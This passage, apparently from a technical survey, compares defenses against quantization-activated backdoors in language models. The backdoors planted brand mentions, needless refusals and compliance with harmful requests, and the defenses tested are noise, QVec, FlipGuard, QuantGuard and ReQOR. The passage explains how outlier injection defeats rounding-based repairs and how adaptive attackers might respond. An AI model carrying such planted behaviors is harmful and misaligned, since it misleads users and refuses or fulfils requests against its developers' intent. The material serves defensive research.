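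On Gemma-2b, QVec cut brand mentions from 80–93% to 0.07%, the original model's rate, under all three zero-shot methods. It reduced needless refusals less completely, from 60.7% to 10.3% under FP4. After the repair, StarCoder-1b wrote secure code 88.8% of the time under NF4, compared with 79.7% at full precision, presumably because QVec had moved the weights further from the harmful copy than the attacker's own cleanup had.

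QVec's drawback is that weights that no attacker has changed also have large errors. If the errors in a block are spread evenly, α = 0.3 makes about 23% of its weights round to the farther value, whether or not anyone has attacked the model. The repaired NF4 copy with the planted brand name scored 31.9% on MMLU, down from 38.9%.

FlipGuard also changes the weights with the largest errors. Its developers have also proposed QuantGuard, which learns how to round instead of following a rule. Zheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Rounding Trap*, give each rounding decision an adjustable variable and train these variables to make weights with large errors round the other way, keep the model's outputs on ordinary text the same, and keep the weights close to their original values. The quantizer then runs the standard algorithm on the adjusted weights. In their tests on six models, the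 planted behaviors fell to about the level of an untampered model.

### Restoring a layer's output

ReQOR (Seo et al., November 2026) corrects each layer's output without changing the quantized weights. Seo and colleagues reason that the full-precision model can serve as the reference because it behaves well, even though an attacker prepared it.

The method runs the quantized model on 50 ordinary prompts and records the inputs that reach each layer. It feeds each input *z* to both versions of the layer and subtracts the quantized output from the full-precision one:

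*c*(*z*) = *f*<sub>full</sub>(*z*) − *f*<sub>quantized</sub>(*z*)

Using the same input for both versions isolates the error that the layer itself adds from errors it inherits from earlier layers. Each difference is a list of thousands of numbers. ReQOR looks for directions, meaning fixed patterns of increases and decreases across that list, that account for most of the differences. It then restores the full-precision output along those directions only:

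*f*<sub>repaired</sub>(*z*) = *f*<sub>quantized</sub>(*z*) + *P* · *c*(*z*)

Here *P* keeps only the part of the difference that lies along the chosen directions. The correction is a simple function of the input, so ReQOR can store it as a small adapter and doesn't need the full-precision model afterwards.

The harmful shift was concentrated in very few directions. In three test cases, restoring the 32 strongest directions in each layer cut the planted behavior to zero, while restoring 32 random ones hardly helped in two cases and removed less than a third of the behavior in the third. Restoring a single direction per layer was also enough in these cases if it was calculated from the layers' outputs. When it was calculated from the weight errors alone, the behavior still appeared in 30% of the tests.

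A full repair restores every direction seen in the 50 prompts, but it raised the average size of four models from 2.81 to 4.90 GiB. Their 32-bit versions averaged 9.74 GiB, so 16-bit versions would take about 4.87 GiB, and a user with that much memory could run the model at 16 bits instead. The 32-direction version is the practical one because it took 2.90 GiB, about 3% more than the quantized model.

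Seo and colleagues show that two existing methods for recovering accuracy lost in quantization, QERA and EoRA, lead to the same correction under ideal conditions. Both methods usually collect their inputs from the full-precision model. In one test, an exact version of QERA left the planted behavior in 6.67% of answers with inputs collected that way, and in none when it used text that the quantized model had generated. Quantizers who already use such methods might therefore gain some protection just by changing the source of the inputs.

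### One test for all the methods

Seo and colleagues compared the repairs on four chat models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. They used three attacks (the 2024 method, the longer-lasting attack on safety training and the contrastive attack) to plant brand mentions, needless refusals and compliance with harmful requests. They quantized each model with LLM.int8(), NF4 and FP4.

The table gives the percentage of tests in which the planted behavior still appeared. The average weights all 36 combinations of model, attack and behavior equally. The MMLU column gives the change in score after each repair, relative to the unrepaired quantized model, in percentage points across the four models. The last column comes from a separate test of outlier injection.

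| Repair | Average | Worst combination | Change in MMLU | Outlier injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4 | 100.0 | – | 68.2 |
| Noise, 0.001 | 1.0 | 10.9 | −2.7 to +0.7 | 58.7 |
| Noise, 0.0001 | 7.4 | 47.6 | +0.5 to +2.7 | – |
| QVec | 0.9 | 6.2 | −11.4 to −4.9 | 65.6 |
| FlipGuard | 6.7 | 33.1 | −2.9 to −0.4 | – |
| QuantGuard | 2.3 | 63.0 | −0.3 to +1.4 | 69.4 |
| ReQOR, 32 directions | 1.7 | 11.8 | +0.5 to +2.3 | 6.9 |
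| ReQOR, full | 0.9 | 11.3 | +0.9 to +3.2 | 0.3 |

Plain noise at the right level did about as well as any other defense against the three older attacks. QVec removed the behavior equally well but reduced general ability the most. QuantGuard kept the behavior at or below 3.8% in 35 of the 36 combinations but failed in the remaining one, where Gemma 2 2B still fulfilled 63% of harmful requests. ReQOR did worst on needless refusals in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which QVec and QuantGuard both reduced to less than 2%.

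The methods' requirements matter as much as these scores. Noise, QVec and FlipGuard each have a strength setting, which their developers chose partly by measuring how much of the attack remained. Someone quantizing a model ordinarily wouldn't know what to measure. QuantGuard and ReQOR avoid this problem. QuantGuard needs 1,000 ordinary text samples and a round of training, while ReQOR needs 50 prompts and no training. ReQOR also didn't reduce the general ability of untampered models, so people could apply it to every model they quantize.

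The comparison may be somewhat unfair to QVec and FlipGuard because Seo and colleagues fixed both methods' settings in advance, which matches the position of a quantizer who knows nothing about the attack. But QVec's search also rejects settings that lower benchmark scores too far. That check needs no knowledge of the attack and might have avoided some of the 11-point loss. ReQOR's developers also ran the comparison themselves, on small models and zero-shot methods. Among these repairs, only noise has results on k-quants.

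### Outlier injection and attackers who adapt

Outlier injection defeats the methods that change rounding because it leaves the affected weights far from a rounding boundary. In the earlier example, one weight of 18.00 made every weight smaller than 1.29 round to zero. Noise of 0.10 can't raise a weight of 0.90 to that threshold, and QVec at α = 0.3 would raise it only to 1.17, which still rounds to zero. Seo and colleagues suggest that QuantGuard fails for the same reason, since it chooses among the allowed values and the outlier has changed those values.

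ReQOR compares outputs, so it doesn't depend on how the weights round. A layer whose corrections have vanished produces visibly different outputs. With 32 directions, ReQOR cut the planted behavior from 68.2% to 6.9% on average, and MMLU scores rose slightly. These averages cover only zero-shot methods. Seo and colleagues did not test ReQOR on the more advanced methods that *Widening the Gap* attacked.

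The attacks in the common test were all public before QVec, FlipGuard and QuantGuard appeared in June 2026, and none was designed to get past ReQOR. The results therefore show how the repairs perform against attackers who didn't expect them. Seo and colleagues say they did not evaluate attacks designed around the activations their method uses and leave this for future work. The main QVec experiments also don't include an attacker who knows about QVec.

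Attackers may adapt to defenses, as ordinary fine-tuning removed much of the 2024 attack, but within a year researchers had built a version that survived it considerably better. ReQOR learns its correction from ordinary prompts, and all the behaviors in its test appeared without an input trigger, so the results don't show whether it would remove a behavior that appears only after a rare phrase.

Repairs also depend on the full-precision model behaving well. If it already misbehaves, a perfect repair makes the quantized copy misbehave in the same way. Yang and colleagues say that QVec doesn't cover such ordinary backdoors, or models processed with an attacker's quantization tool. *Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (Yang, 2026) proposes a method for both ordinary and compression-activated backdoors, and illustrates it with pictures of road signs.

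A malicious adapter needs different treatment because the base model is sound. Li and colleagues considered shrinking the adapter's contribution, removing its smallest weights, and retraining it on correctly labeled examples with the quantized base. Removing the smallest weights left most of the attack intact. The malicious adapters' weight statistics were close to those of benign ones, so inspecting the weights would not reliably reveal them.

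### Repaired copies no longer match

Most of these repairs conflict with re-derivation, the exact recomputation that Liu and Tsai use to check a quantized file against its stated source. Noise, QVec, FlipGuard and QuantGuard all change which values the weights round to. A verifier who starts from the developer's release will get a different file and can't tell from the mismatch whether the publisher repaired the model or tampered with it.

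A quantizer could also publish the repaired full-precision weights, but the verifier would then have to judge how they differ from the developer's weights. If the repair consists of adding noise, publishing the random seed and the noise level would in principle let others repeat it exactly. QuantGuard would be harder to repeat because it involves training.

ReQOR avoids part of the problem by leaving the quantized weights unchanged and putting the correction in a separate adapter. The weights can still match a recomputed copy, but the adapter is another file to check, and calculating it requires running the model, which may give slightly different results on different computers.

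### What users, quantizers and hubs can do now

No single precaution covers a dishonest quantizer, a prepared source and a poisoned template. For users, the main options are:

| Step | Failure it addresses | What it doesn't address |
|---|---|---|
| Use the developer's own quantized copy | A dishonest outside quantizer | A dishonest developer or a stolen account |
| Download the developer's release and quantize it locally | A quantizer who alters the weights or the template | A source prepared to misbehave when quantized |
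| Record the file's hash and the repository version | Someone replacing the file later | A file that was harmful from the start |
| Read the chat template in the downloaded file and compare it with the developer's | A poisoned template | Altered weights |
| Test the quantized copy against its source | Altered weights, a prepared source and ordinary damage | Rare subjects and trigger phrases |

Either of the first two steps removes most of the risk for a popular release from a known developer, but not for a fine-tuned model from an unknown account. The user should test such a model at the precision they plan to use. If they have enough memory, they can instead run it at full precision, where a quantization-conditioned backdoor stays inactive.

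Hugging Face's ready-made commands don't include a hash, so a user who wants this protection has to download the file once, record its SHA-256 hash and set the software to load the saved copy. The template to read is the one inside that file, not the one on the hub's page.

Quantizers are better placed than users to test for planted behavior, because they already have the full-precision source. If they gave both the source and the Q4_K_M copy a few dozen ordinary questions, harmful requests and programming tasks, they would catch the three behaviors in the published GGUF attacks. For a source from an unknown account, a quantizer could also add noise to its weights and say so on the model card. The right amount of noise varies by model, so they would need to check that general ability holds up. They still couldn't be sure that the noise had removed all the planted behavior.

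Egashira and colleagues recommend that people evaluate quantized models carefully before using them. They also recommend that hubs test whether uploaded full-precision models misbehave when quantized, and set guidelines for developers to report how their models perform after quantization. In 2024, they wrote that such thorough evaluation was entirely absent from popular model-sharing platforms. For developers, they suggest training methods that keep weights small, since large weights make the attack easier. This might help protect a release from someone who later modifies it, but an attacker training their own model would ignore the advice.

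Testing every upload would take a lot of computing time, but testing only the popular ones would not. Suppose a hub ran 300 prompts on five quantized files from each of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories and generated 200 tokens per answer. At llama.cpp's measured speed of 72 tokens a second for an 8-billion-parameter model at Q4_K_M, this would take one machine about ten days. Running the full-precision sources would add about five days, and larger models would take longer. Reading the few thousand distinct chat templates would take even less work.
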